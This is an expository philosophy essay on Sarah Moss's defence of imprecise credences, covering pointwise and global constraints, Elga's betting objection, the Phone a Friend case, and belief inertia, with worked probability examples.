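# Sarah Moss on Imprecise Credences: Dilation, Reflection and Belief Inertia

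## Imprecise credences and two kinds of rational rule

Standard Bayesian theory represents a person's degrees of belief with a single probability function. If her credences are imprecise, a set of probability functions represents them instead. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can have imprecise credences. Defenders such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce hold that thin or ambiguous evidence often supports no exact number, so a person who settles on one goes beyond her evidence. Among the critics, Roger White argues that people with imprecise credences fail to defer to their own better-informed future selves, and Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), argues that they have no sensible way to bet.

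In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Sarah Moss (2020) defends imprecise credences against objections of this kind. She argues that their defenders have more ways to respond than either side has noticed, but she does not try to prove that rationality ever requires imprecise credences, or even permits them. Defenders usually take a familiar rule for a single probability function and apply it to each function in the set. A rule could instead concern the set as a whole, and Moss thinks that such rules can remove several of the standard objections. This defence is persuasive only if there is some reason to accept the rule that does not come from the objection itself.

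### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. If you know only that someone has shuffled an ordinary pack of cards, your credence that the top card is a red picture card should be 6/52. On the standard Bayesian view, you have a credence in every proposition you can entertain. If you are rational, your credences form a probability function, meaning that no proposition gets less than 0, a proposition that must be true gets 1, and your credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of your credences in each.

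The standard view also has a rule for learning, called conditionalization. Let m be your probability function, H a hypothesis and E the evidence that you are about to receive. Your conditional credence in H given E is

m(H | E) = m(H and E) / m(E),

and on learning E and nothing else you should adopt that value as your new credence in H. Anna Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example in which a person starts with a credence of 0.5 in H, 0.2 in E, and 0.9 in H given E. An experiment shows that E is true, and her credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

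The doubt about this picture concerns the starting numbers. Elga, who ends up defending precision, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Unlike a pack of cards, the bag gives you no way to calculate how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste.

### Joyce's three urns

Joyce argues for imprecision using an example with three urns of black and white balls. You are about to draw one ball, and Joyce asks how confident you should be that it will be black.

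With the *known urn*, you know that exactly half the balls are black. Your credence should be 0.5.

You know that someone picked the *random urn* at random from eleven urns, in which the share of black balls runs from none to all in steps of a tenth. Each mix is equally likely and the average share is a half, so your credence should again be 0.5.

With the *mystery urn*, you know nothing about the mix.

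The precise model assigns black a credence of 0.5 for both the known urn and the random urn, but the two credences respond differently to new evidence. Suppose you draw a black ball, put it back and prepare to draw again. For the known urn, your credence in black stays at 0.5. For the random urn, the probability of drawing black twice is the average of the squared shares of black balls, which is 0.35, and dividing by 0.5 gives a new credence of 0.7. What Joyce calls the balance of evidence is even between black and white for both urns, but the evidence has more weight for the known urn, so one draw does not shift your credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that defenders of precise credences point to this resilience when critics accuse them of ignoring the weight of evidence.

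The mystery urn is harder to handle with precise credences. A natural response is to treat every mix as equally likely, but then your credences exactly match those for the random urn, even though you know of no random selection in this case. Treating all possibilities alike also gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are described. Jake Chandler has pressed a version of this point. Suppose you know only that some quantity X lies between 1 and 2. If you spread your credence evenly over the values of X, your credence that X is below 1.5 is 0.5. If you spread it evenly over the values of 1/X, which carries the same information, your credence that X is below 1.5 is 2/3.

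Joyce concludes that you should not pick a number for the mystery urn. In a passage that Elga quotes, he writes that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Aron Vallinder describes the policy behind this view, which is that your beliefs should include every probability function that is in some sense compatible with your evidence. The mystery urn could contain any proportion of black balls, from none to all, and nothing you know makes one proportion more probable than another. So your credence in black should include every value from 0 to 1, which makes it maximally imprecise.

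The policy needs careful wording, because the random urn could also contain any mix from none to all. White formulated, but did not endorse, what he called the chance grounding thesis, on which your credence should cover every chance that your evidence leaves open. Taken literally, it would spread your credence for the random urn across all eleven shares, although you know how you got the urn and 0.5 seems exactly right. Joyce replaces it with a weaker demand that applies only when the range of open chances is *all* the relevant evidence you have, as it is for the mystery urn but not for the random one.

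Some patterns of choice also lend support to imprecise credences. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be a person's credences in the three colours. If she maximizes expected winnings, her first choice requires r > b, while her second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No single probability function fits both choices. If her credences are instead represented by a set of functions in which b ranges from 0 to 2/3, her choices could at least be explained by a preference for bets whose odds she knows. This is weaker support than the earlier urn examples give, since not everyone chooses this way, and some economists attribute the pattern to a habit of suspecting whoever offers the bet.

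Some defenders of imprecise credences hold weaker views than Joyce's. Mahtani distinguishes those who think that poor evidence *requires* an imprecise credence from those who think that it only permits one, and so would allow a credence of exactly 0.5 for the mystery urn. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Susanna Rinard rejects credences that span the full range from 0 to 1, even when there is no evidence, partly because she thinks they are inconsistent with plausible judgments about which of two claims a person is more confident in.

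### The representor

Bas van Fraassen introduced the word *representor* for the set R of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs at a time. Writers often compare it to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions and the whole committee represents you. Whatever is true of every member is true of you. For example, if every member gives rain a higher probability than snow, you are more confident of rain. If the members disagree about which is more likely, there is no fact about which you are more confident of.

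For a proposition p, Moss writes R[p] for the set of values that the members of R give to p:

R[p] = {m(p) : m ∈ R}.

Joyce holds that R[black] = {0.5} for the known urn and R[black] = [0, 1] for the mystery urn, where black is the proposition that you draw a black ball.

When you learn E, you update your representor by dropping any function that gave E probability 0 and conditionalizing each of the others on E.

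R[p] is a useful summary of R, but it leaves out much of it. Suppose someone's representor has just two members. One gives probability 1 to an even mix of black and white, as for the known urn, and the other gives probability 1/11 to each of eleven mixes, as for the random urn. Both give 0.5 to black, so R[black] = {0.5}, the same value as for someone with a single probability function that gives 0.5 to black. She then draws a black ball and puts it back. The two functions now give 0.5 and 0.7 to black on the next draw, so her credence becomes {0.5, 0.7}. Her response to evidence depends on the whole set, so a rule about the set can constrain more than a rule about the range of values for one proposition.

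### Pointwise and global constraints

Moss calls any set of representors a constraint. The constraint that corresponds to a rule is the set of all the representors that satisfy it. Her definitions are these:

- A constraint C is *pointwise* if and only if there is a set S of probability functions such that, for every representor R, R is in C if and only if R ⊆ S.
- C is *global* if and only if it is not pointwise.
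- C is *strongly global* if and only if every representor in C has more than one member.
- C is *weakly global* if and only if it is global and some representor in C has exactly one member.

If a rule is pointwise, you can test whether a representor satisfies it by checking whether each member belongs to the set S. For example, "every member gives 0.5 to heads" is a pointwise rule about a coin, where S is the set of all functions that give 0.5 to heads. The requirement that every member obey the probability axioms is also pointwise.

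The rule "*at least one* member gives 0.5 to heads", by contrast, is global. A representor whose two members give heads 0.5 and 0.9 satisfies it, but no longer does if the first member is removed. Removing members can never break a pointwise rule, because any part of a set that lies inside S also lies inside S. The rule is only weakly global, since a person whose single probability function gives heads 0.5 also satisfies it. Moss compares weakly global rules to lifting a piano, which a group can do without each person in it doing so, but which a very strong person could do alone.

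The rule "for every number from 0 to 1, some member gives heads that number" is strongly global, because no single function could satisfy it. Moss compares it to a band director's order that a marching band spread out and fill a football field, which no musician could carry out alone.

Moss illustrates a limit of the analogy with groups using the rule "have precise credences", the traditional Bayesian demand for precision. This rule is global, of the weak kind, although one might expect it to be pointwise because only representors with exactly one member satisfy it. If it were pointwise, some set S would define it, and any two different functions f and g would both be in S, since {f} and {g} each satisfy the rule. But then {f, g} would be a subset of S and would also satisfy the rule, although it has two members. Testing the members one by one cannot show whether a set has exactly one member,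 because that depends on the size of the set.

Joyce's verdict on the mystery urn is also global. In one of Mahtani's examples, you know only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The demand that your credence match this range has two parts. The first is pointwise: no member may give heads a value outside the range. The second is strongly global: for every value inside the range, some member must give heads that value. A rule that ties each member's credences to the known chances, such as David Lewis's Principal Principle, yields only the first part, because it keeps the members inside the range but doesn't require them to fill it. Anyone who thinks that poor evidence requires a wide credence has therefore already accepted a global rule, and can hardly object to Moss's proposals merely because they are global.

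### Imprecision as suspended judgment

Moss's account of what a representor represents gives her a further reason to expect global rules. She starts from a common model of ordinary belief, in which a proposition is a set of possible worlds. You believe a proposition when it contains every world that might, for all you believe, be the actual one. You suspend judgment about it when it contains some but not all of those worlds.

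She carries this over to claims about probability. The claim that Jones is at least 0.6 likely to smoke corresponds to the set of probability functions that give at least 0.6 to Jones's smoking. You believe the claim when every member of your representor is in that set, and you suspend judgment about it when only some members are. Moss writes, "Imprecision *just is* the suspension of probabilistic judgment." She follows Jane Friedman in treating suspension as a distinct attitude of settled neutrality, which someone who has never considered the question does not have.

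On this reading, to satisfy a pointwise rule is to believe the probabilistic claim that corresponds to S. A theory of rationality with only pointwise rules could therefore require you to believe probabilistic claims, but not to suspend judgment about them. Suspending judgment about a claim takes at least two members, one that satisfies the claim and one that does not, so any rule that requires suspension is strongly global. A rule that only forbids you to reject a claim outright is usually weakly global, since it requires at least one member that satisfies the claim. Nobody finds it odd that, in the case of ordinary belief, a person with no evidence about whether the number of stars is even ought to suspend judgment. If imprecision is suspended judgment, we should expect similar requirements for probabilistic claims.

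A defender of precise credences can reject the first step by holding that to have a credence of 0.5, or more generally the least committal probability function available, already *is* to suspend judgment. That may be a fair account of suspending judgment about whether the ball is black. But it does not cover suspending judgment about how likely black is, because a single function either satisfies or fails to satisfy any probabilistic claim. Someone with a credence of 0.5 for the mystery urn believes that black is exactly 0.5 likely, just as she does for the known urn. Moss acknowledges other interpretations of representors but sets them aside. A reader who prefers one of those can keep all of Moss's definitions, but loses this reason for thinking that rationality includes global rules.

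Moss applies these ideas to three puzzles. The first, about choice, includes Elga's bets and a less familiar case in which turning down evidence that seems well worth its price is better according to every member of a person's representor. The second is belief inertia, in which someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 for the mystery urn still has that range after any number of draws. The third is dilation, in which a credence becomes less precise whichever way the evidence turns out. This seems to violate Reflection, the principle that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have after rational learning.

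## Betting and paying for evidence

If your credence in rain is a range rather than a single number, it doesn't determine how much you should pay for a bet on rain. Elga argues that there is no acceptable rule for deciding how to bet with such a credence, and concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise credences.

### Elga's two bets

Let H be some proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you two bets on H, one straight after the other:

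- *Bet A:* you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- *Bet B:* you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming. You care only about money, each dollar matters to you as much as the last, and your opinion about H stays the same. If you take both bets, you are certain to gain $5. Elga doesn't think you have to take both, since someone who is almost sure of rain does better with Bet B alone. But he holds that no perfectly rational person would refuse both, because they would end up with nothing when they could have had the $5.

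If you have a precise credence in H, at least one of the bets is always worth taking. If your credence is x, the expected value of Bet A is 15 − 25x dollars, and that of Bet B is 25x − 10 dollars. Bet A is worth taking if x is below 0.6, and Bet B if x is above 0.4. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose that your credence in H is [0.1, 0.8]. As the credence rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A falls from $12.50 to −$5, and that of Bet B rises from −$7.50 to $10. If, as seems natural, you may either take or refuse a bet whose expected value is positive on some members of your representor and negative on others, then you may refuse Bet A and, a moment later, refuse Bet B.

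Many published decision rules are permissive in this way. Levi recognized and accepted this consequence because he thought a rational person need not rely on the same probability function in two different decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits that he has no further argument against it. He can only ask readers to imagine someone who fully understands the set-up and turns down both bets, and to agree that she has made a mistake.

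Strict rules avoid the mistake by turning the range into a single number. On the midpoint rule, someone with a credence of [0.1, 0.8] bets as if her credence were 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to her. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of imprecise credences, because it would be odd if evidence too poor to fix an exact probability still fixed an exact price.

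The midpoint rule is worse than Elga first thought. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he credits Moss with showing that a person who follows it may bet in a way that matches no precise credences. For example, suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and your credence that each horse will win is [0, 1]. Under the midpoint rule, you value a ticket that pays $100 if a given horse wins at $50, so you would pay up to $150 for three tickets, one on each horse, that together pay exactly $100.

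Elga also withdrew part of his case against permissive rules. One rule on his original list is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across the members of your representor, is highest. He had claimed that someone who follows it could refuse both bets. But suppose your credence in H is maximally imprecise and you can foresee your later choice. If you take Bet A, you will then take Bet B as well, because the pair guarantees $5 while Bet A alone could lose $10. If you refuse Bet A, you will also refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$10. You are therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so the rule requires you to take Bet A. Elga concedes that this rule escapes his argument, so the argument does not rule out every way of acting on imprecise credences. He still objects that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to *avoid* relevant information.

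### Rules that look beyond the present choice

In the 2010 paper, Elga considers three further proposals, which he calls global rules because they concern a person's other choices as well as the one at hand. Moss's global constraints instead concern a representor as a whole at one time.

*Narrowing.* When you refuse Bet A, your credence in H narrows from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8], and you will then want Bet B. Elga objects that your opinion has changed without any evidence. He imagines someone whose credence in rain is so imprecise that she may wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. On this proposal, she becomes confident of rain by putting on the poncho, although she knows her clothes have no bearing on the weather.

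According to the planning proposal, when you refuse Bet A you form a plan to take Bet B, and rationality requires you to carry it out. Elga compares two situations. In the first, Sally refuses Bet A and then considers Bet B. In the second, she considers Bet B without having been offered Bet A. Her beliefs about rain and the payoffs from Bet B are the same in both, and she cares only about money. Yet the proposal lets her refuse Bet B only in the second. If breaking a plan would upset her, she cares about something besides money, which contradicts the description of the case. If it would not, Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no better than a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers disagree, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who point out that people who keep to their plans can do better overall at getting what they want.

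On the *Sequences* view, each refusal is rational on its own, but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga again replies that when Sally considers Bet B, her earlier refusal makes no difference to anything she cares about, so it cannot affect whether she may refuse Bet B.

### Acting on one member of the set

Moss answered Elga in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015). She agrees that a person who refuses both bets in quick succession is usually irrational, but denies that it is always irrational to pass up a sure gain. On her account, you *identify with* one member of your representor and choose whatever has the highest expected value according to that member. The other members stay in the set, so your credence is still imprecise. You may also come to identify with a different member without learning anything new.

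Moss's main example concerns an elderly mother who must move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city. A psychologist will soon recommend whichever home would make her happier, and you find the question impossible to judge. After agonizing over it, you conclude that she will be happier with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. By the next morning you are having second thoughts, although you have no new evidence. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you now expect to be flying out to visit her. Making both trades would have left you with the same number of miles and one more ticket. Moss thinks that both refusals were rational, even if you knew from the start that both offers were coming. She calls this "a simple and familiar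 way in which we can rationally change our minds".

Elga's case looks different because the bets come within moments of each other. Moss thinks it usually takes time and effort to identify with a new member. Someone who refuses Bet A and then immediately Bet B has probably not changed her mind, and no single member recommends refusing both. Moss predicts that we will judge such people more leniently the more evidence we have that they did reconsider.

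This account avoids Elga's objection about Sally, because whether she may refuse Bet B depends only on the member she identifies with at that moment. It also fits the view Moss defended in another 2015 paper, *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy*, that what is rational for you at a given time depends on your state of mind at that time, and that few or no basic rules tie your present choices to your past ones. By contrast, Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, thinks that a rational person facing an indeterminate question resolves it arbitrarily, but that her choice then constrains her later ones. This makes it easier to explain why Sally should take Bet B after refusing Bet A, but Elga would ask why an arbitrary choice should bind her once it is over.

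Moss says little about what identifying with a member involves, so a critic could say that the person in her example simply has precise credences that change overnight. Moss dismissed the difference between these descriptions as one in name only, but Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, thinks it is real. He proposes that identifying with a credence of 0.7 in rain means *accepting* that rain is 0.7 likely, which is to take this for granted for the purposes of some decision. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without believing it, and a builder whose subcontractors have quoted price ranges can plan on the assumption that every job will cost the top of its range. Acceptance can vary with one's purposes, whereas belief should not, because it aims at truth. In the example of the elderly mother, your credence stays the same overnight and only what you accept changes.

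Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a harder objection based on the common pattern of choices with Ellsberg's urn. Moss must explain a person's bet on red over blue by saying that they identify with a member of their credal set that makes blue less likely than red. She must explain the same person's bet on "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" by saying that they identify with a member that makes blue more likely. Now suppose the person makes the two choices in quick succession. If people can rationally switch that fast, they can also rationally refuse both of Elga's bets. If they can't, Moss has to call the Ellsberg choices irrational, although those choices are part of the reason many people take imprecise credences seriously.

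Lennertz replies that the question is whether the two decisions belong to different inquiries, not how close together they come. A student can accept Newton's laws in a mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one, but should not switch between them halfway through a problem. He thinks Ellsberg's two choices count as different inquiries because the same preference for known odds leads a person to assume that blue is unlikely in one and likely in the other. He says Elga's two bets are of the same kind as each other. But they also seem to pass his test for different inquiries. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will assume that H is likely when she considers Bet A, which loses if H is true, and unlikely when she considers Bet B. If that makes them different inquiries, she may refuse both bets. Bradley's objection therefore still stands, unless Moss gives up either Elga's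 verdict about the bets or the usual verdict about Ellsberg's urn.

### Phone a Friend

The problem of cheap evidence comes from Moss's later paper on global constraints, and it does not depend on a series of choices. In a case called Phone a Friend, you must say whether some proposition p is true. You win $100 if you are right and lose $100 if you are wrong. Before answering, you may pay $20 to phone a friend who is certain to know.

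Suppose your representor has two members, m1 and m2. m1 assigns p a probability near 1, and m2 assigns it a probability near 0. You might be in this position if you have strong evidence about p but cannot work out whether it supports p or counts against it. Each member also includes a prediction about what you would guess.

| | m1 | m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of p | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability that you would guess that p is true | 1 | 0 |
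| Probability that your guess would be right | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected value of guessing | $98 | $98 |
| Expected value of phoning | $80 | $80 |

The expected value of guessing is 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $100 = $98. Phoning costs $20 and guarantees that you win $100, for a net gain of $80. Guessing therefore has the higher expected value according to both members.

The puzzle also needs a unanimity rule: if one option has a higher expected value than another according to every member of your representor, you should not choose the second. This is one of the least controversial rules for acting on imprecise credences, and it forbids you to phone. Yet you have no idea whether p is true, and $20 seems a very good price for finding out when $200 depends on the answer.

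Lennertz suggests that you could accept that p is about 0.5 likely. Guessing would then be worth nothing on average, so you should phone. He discusses a version in which a wrong guess costs nothing, but even then guessing would be worth only $50. He allows that you might instead accept one of the extreme values and guess, which he considers more foolhardy than irrational. The weakness of this answer is that no member of your representor gives p a probability of 0.5. Lennertz has other examples in which accepting a probability outside one's range is sensible. For instance, someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.51073 to 0.54924 may round it to 0.5 when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But rounding is harmless there because it makes no significant difference to the decision, whereas accepting 0.5 in Phone a Friend reverses the decision.

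### Convexity

Moss's first remedy is to require that representors be convex, which means that whenever two functions are in the set, all their weighted averages are too. If your representor contained m1 and m2, it would also have to include their half-and-half average, which gives p a probability of 0.5. The rule is weakly global, since a representor with only one function satisfies it.

Richard Jeffrey raised a well-known objection to convexity. Two propositions A and B are independent according to a function m if m(A and B) = m(A) × m(B), so that learning one would not change the probability of the other. Suppose you have two mystery urns, filled by strangers who have never met, and let A and B be the propositions that you draw black from the first urn and from the second. You might want A and B to be independent according to every member of your representor. Suppose one member assigns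 0.2 to each proposition, and so 0.04 to both being true, while another assigns 0.8 to each, and so 0.64 to both. Their average assigns 0.5 to each but 0.34 to both, when independence would require 0.25. According to this average, drawing black from the first urn would raise the probability of drawing black from the second to 0.68.

Moss gives a stronger version of the objection. Let f and g be any two functions that treat A and B as independent, and let h be their half-and-half average. Then

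h(A and B) − h(A) × h(B) = ¼ × (f(A) − g(A)) × (f(B) − g(B)).

The right-hand side is zero only if f and g agree about A or agree about B, so the problem arises for every pair of members that disagree about both. Therefore, if your representor is convex and all its members treat A and B as independent, you must have a precise credence in at least one of the two propositions. This is hard to accept for someone who thinks we should have imprecise credences about both mystery urns.

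A simpler difficulty is that convexity does not solve Phone a Friend as the table describes it. The average of m1 and m2 gives probability 0.5 to p and 0.5 to your guessing that p is true. But it gives 0.495 to p being true and your guessing that it is true, and 0.495 to p being false and your guessing that it is false. According to the average, then, you still guess right with probability 0.99, and guessing is still worth $98. Other weightings give the same result, because an option's expected value according to a weighted average of two functions is the same weighted average of its expected values according to each. So if guessing beats phoning according to both m1 and m2, it beats phoning according to every mixture of them.

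Convexity does help if "answer that p is true" and "answer that p is false" count as separate options, as they do in Lennertz's version. The values of the options then don't depend on predictions about what you would guess. According to m1, the first answer is worth $98 and the second −$98, and m2 reverses these values. The unanimity rule no longer forbids phoning, because neither answer beats it according to both members. But Moss's account in *Credal Dilemmas* includes a stricter rule, that you may choose an option only if it is best according to some member, and phoning still fails this rule if m1 and m2 are the only members. Convexity adds members according to which phoning is best. Either answer is worth $0 according to the half-and-half average of m1 and m2, and phoning is best according to every member that gives p a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

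### Global Independence

Moss's second remedy does work for the version in the table. Your guess is independent of whether p is true according to m1, because m1 makes it certain what you would guess, and the same holds for m2. But the two members together link your guess to the truth, because the one that makes p likely also makes it certain that you would guess p. Every member therefore makes it 0.99 likely that you would guess right, even though you have no idea what the right answer is. Checking each member separately for independence would not reveal this link.

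*Global Independence* applies to propositions A and B that you have no reason to connect. It requires that for each x in R[A] and each y in R[B], some member m has m(A) = x and m(B) = y. In Phone a Friend, the values for p are 0.99 and 0.01, and the values for your guessing that p is true are 1 and 0. m1 and m2 cover only two of the four combinations. The rule therefore adds m3, which assigns 0.99 to p and 0 to your guessing that p is true, and m4, which assigns 0.01 and 1. According to either of these, you would guess right with probability only 0.01, so guessing is worth −$98. Phoning is still worth $80, so the members are no longer unanimous and you may phone.

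You may also guess, since m1 and m2 are still in the set. If you think a rational person *must* phone, you need a further rule. One candidate is the rule Elga conceded in his errata, which favours phoning because the lowest expected value of phoning is $80, compared with −$98 for guessing.

Global Independence has some appeal apart from this puzzle. If every member of your representor gave black the same probability from the first mystery urn as from the second, you would be certain that black is equally likely from both, although nothing you know supports that. The rule keeps unsupported opinions of this sort out of your representor.

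It is less clear when the rule should cover predictions about your own acts. If your hunches about questions like this one have been right 99 times out of 100, you have good reason to expect your guess to be right, so guessing is worth about $98 and you should keep your $20. Without such a record, the link between m1's confidence in p and its prediction about your guess seems to come from imagining someone whose only probability function is m1, and who would therefore guess that p is true. But your representor also contains m2, so m1 gives you no reason to expect that guess from yourself.

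Global Independence causes trouble when combined with Moss's earlier account of action. To phone, someone would have to identify with m3 or m4. If she identifies with m3, she is 0.99 confident that p is true, but certain that she would say it is false if she had to guess. Yet Moss holds that people rarely switch members within moments, so she would probably still identify with m3 when the time came to guess, and would then say that p is true. She would be paying $20 to guard against a mistake she was unlikely to make. Moss could avoid this by treating the two answers as separate options, but she would then need convexity to make phoning permissible, and would have to answer Jeffrey's objection.

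## Belief inertia: credences that no evidence moves

In Phone a Friend, the unanimity rule stops you from buying evidence that seems cheap. A separate problem arises even when evidence is free, because a maximally imprecise credence may stay exactly the same however much you learn.

Isaac Levi discussed belief inertia in 1980, and the statistician Peter Walley did so in 1991. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Walley calls models of complete ignorance "rather trivial" and doesn't expect them to have much practical use. Roger White raised the problem as an objection to imprecise credences in 2010, and Moss quotes his complaint.

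### Rinard's urn

Rinard describes an urn of marbles. You know only that either all of them are green (H1) or exactly one tenth are (H2). If ignorance calls for the widest possible range, your credence in H1 should be (0, 1), meaning every value between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints.

You now draw n marbles, putting each one back, and all of them are green. This was certain to happen if H1 is true and had a probability of (1/10)^n if H2 is true. A member of your representor that started with a credence of t in H1 therefore moves to

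t / (t + (1 − t) × (1/10)^n).

Each green marble multiplies the odds on H1 by ten. After three green marbles, a member of your credal set that started at 0.5 has reached 0.999, but one that started at about 0.00001 has only reached 0.01. For any number of green marbles and any value between 0 and 1, some member started low enough to be at that value now. Rinard points out that your credence in H1 would still cover the whole range after four billion green marbles. Your credence that the next marble will be green would also still be (0.1, 1).

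If your credence in H1 instead starts with a narrower range, from 0.1 to 0.9, three green marbles move it to between about 0.991 and 0.9999.

Since R[p] leaves out much of R, an unchanged range does not guarantee an unchanged representor. But if the representor has exactly one member for each starting value of t, it again has exactly one member for each value after a green draw. The set of credence assignments to H1 and all future draws is therefore the same as before.

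Some evidence can still move the credence. A single white marble would refute H1, and every member of the set would drop to 0. But no run of green marbles could make you more confident of H1 than of H2.

Joyce accepts a result of this kind for a coin of unknown bias. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes in a passage that Vallinder quotes, because learning requires some prior view about how the data should change your beliefs. This is reasonable for a representor that contains every probability function. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a function that gives each of two tosses a 0.5 probability of heads but becomes almost certain of tails on the second toss if the first lands heads. If you can't exclude functions like that, you have no view about what the first toss shows. In Rinard's urn, however, every member of your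 representor multiplies the odds on H1 by ten when you draw a green marble. Your credence in H1 still doesn't change, even though you have a view about how the evidence bears on it.

### Joyce's remedy and Vallinder's proof

Joyce also suggested a way out for people who find inertia unacceptable, although it conflicts with his own view that beliefs should not go beyond the evidence. In the coin case, each member spreads its probability over the coin's possible biases, or chances of heads, and Joyce's remedy is to remove two kinds of member. "Pigheaded" members give probability 0 to a whole stretch of biases, such as those from 0.7 to 0.8, so no series of tosses could raise that probability, even if the true bias lies there. "Extremist" members give heads a probability near 1 or near 0 before any toss. Joyce expected that, without these members, your credence in heads would shrink to a narrow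 range around 0.5 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

Vallinder proved that it need not. His proof uses Beta distributions, a standard family of curves for spreading probability over the possible biases. You can describe each one by its mean μ, which is its initial probability of heads, and its strength s, which is roughly the number of tosses that the initial opinion is worth. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is

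(sμ + h) / (s + n).

No Beta distribution is pigheaded, because each gives some probability to every stretch of biases. Suppose your representor contains all those with means between 0.4 and 0.6, so that none is extremist either, and suppose s has no upper limit. You then see 80 heads in 100 tosses. A member with a mean of 0.5 and a strength of 10 moves to about 0.77. But a member with a mean of 0.47 and a strength of 1,000 only moves to 0.5. In general, a member ends up at a value c if its initial mean was

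μ = c + (cn − h) / s.

As s grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. So for every c between 0.4 and 0.6, some member that starts inside the range ends at c after the tosses. The weakest members move almost all the way to 0.8, the observed frequency of heads. The evidence has therefore doubled the width of your credence in heads on the next toss, from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.8). You would have the same range after 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

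Vallinder regards this as a milder form of inertia than Rinard's, because the range can at least expand. But it can never become narrower than it was at the start. He suggests another restriction that he thinks would make learning possible. Beta distributions are usually written with the parameters α = sμ and β = s(1 − μ), and he would require that neither be more than m times the other, for some fixed m. This doesn't work, because it limits the mean μ but not the strength s. If m is 1.5, the means run from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the example above.

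Each member of this representor would eventually get close to the true bias, though some would take a very long time. So a person with precise credences would learn from the tosses, though perhaps slowly. Vallinder adds that a defender of precise credences must at worst permit stubborn opinions, whereas Joyce's policy of including every function compatible with your evidence requires them.

Joyce could reply that coins of wholly unknown bias are rare, but Vallinder argues that on Joyce's policy inertia would affect nearly all our beliefs. If someone has no evidence yet, the Principal Principle fixes her credence in rain given each possible chance of rain, but it doesn't limit how she spreads her credence over those chances, so her credence in rain could take any value. The same goes for every other proposition that could be true or false. To work out a coin's chance of heads from its symmetrical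 shape, she would first need to be confident that its size and the time of day make no difference, and her credence in any such theory is also maximally imprecise. To rely on an expert, she would first need to be confident that the person is one. Vallinder concludes that she would stay maximally imprecise about everything that her evidence doesn't logically prove or refute.

Another possible escape is to change how people update, by dropping every member that gave the evidence less than some minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.2 in Rinard's urn, a single green marble would take your credence in H1 from (0, 1) to about (0.56, 1), which is a large change for one draw. Vallinder points out two further problems. The order in which you learn things could affect your final credence, and you could end up with no members at all.

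### Moss's appeal to open-mindedness

Moss's answer begins with people who have precise credences. Her first premise is that they should not be so stubborn that no evidence could change their minds. The best-known rule along these lines is Regularity, which forbids a credence of 0 in anything possible, and therefore a credence of 1 in anything that could be false. If your credence in H1 is 0, it will stay 0 however many green marbles you see.

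Her second premise is that we can accept this ideal of open-mindedness as a basic part of being rational, without deriving it from another principle. Her third is that the ideal also applies to people with imprecise credences. It follows that an inert credence is irrational, even for someone who has no evidence.

Let R_E be your representor after you learn E. Your credence in p is inert over a set of possible evidence if R_E[p] = R[p] for every E in that set.

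Regularity doesn't rule out inertia, because it is a pointwise rule that every member of the representor in Rinard's urn can satisfy. Moss argues that a rule against inertness can be global, and the urn shows why a pointwise one would fail. A pointwise rule would be defined by a set S of permitted functions. A person whose only probability function gives H1 a value strictly between 0 and 1 is not inert, since one green marble would change her credence, so S would have to include every such function. But then the representor containing all of these functions would also satisfy the rule, even though it is inert over runs of green marbles.

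It is unclear whether this argument explains why inertia is irrational or only asserts it. Vallinder says that nobody has found a principle that excludes exactly the functions that respond too little to evidence. The Principal Principle excludes too few, and the rule of treating all possibilities alike excludes too many. Moss's second premise is a fair answer to a critic who favours precise credences, because that critic also thinks some precise credences respond too little to evidence and has no better account of why that is irrational.

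The argument is less effective against Joyce. He could accept the ideal for each member of a representor but deny that it applies to the whole, so the third premise needs support. Moss's view that imprecision is suspended judgment gives it some support. On that view, the person with Rinard's urn suspends judgment about whether H1 is more likely than H2, and would still do so after four billion green marbles. She is no more open to that evidence than someone who was certain of H2 from the start would be to evidence for H1.

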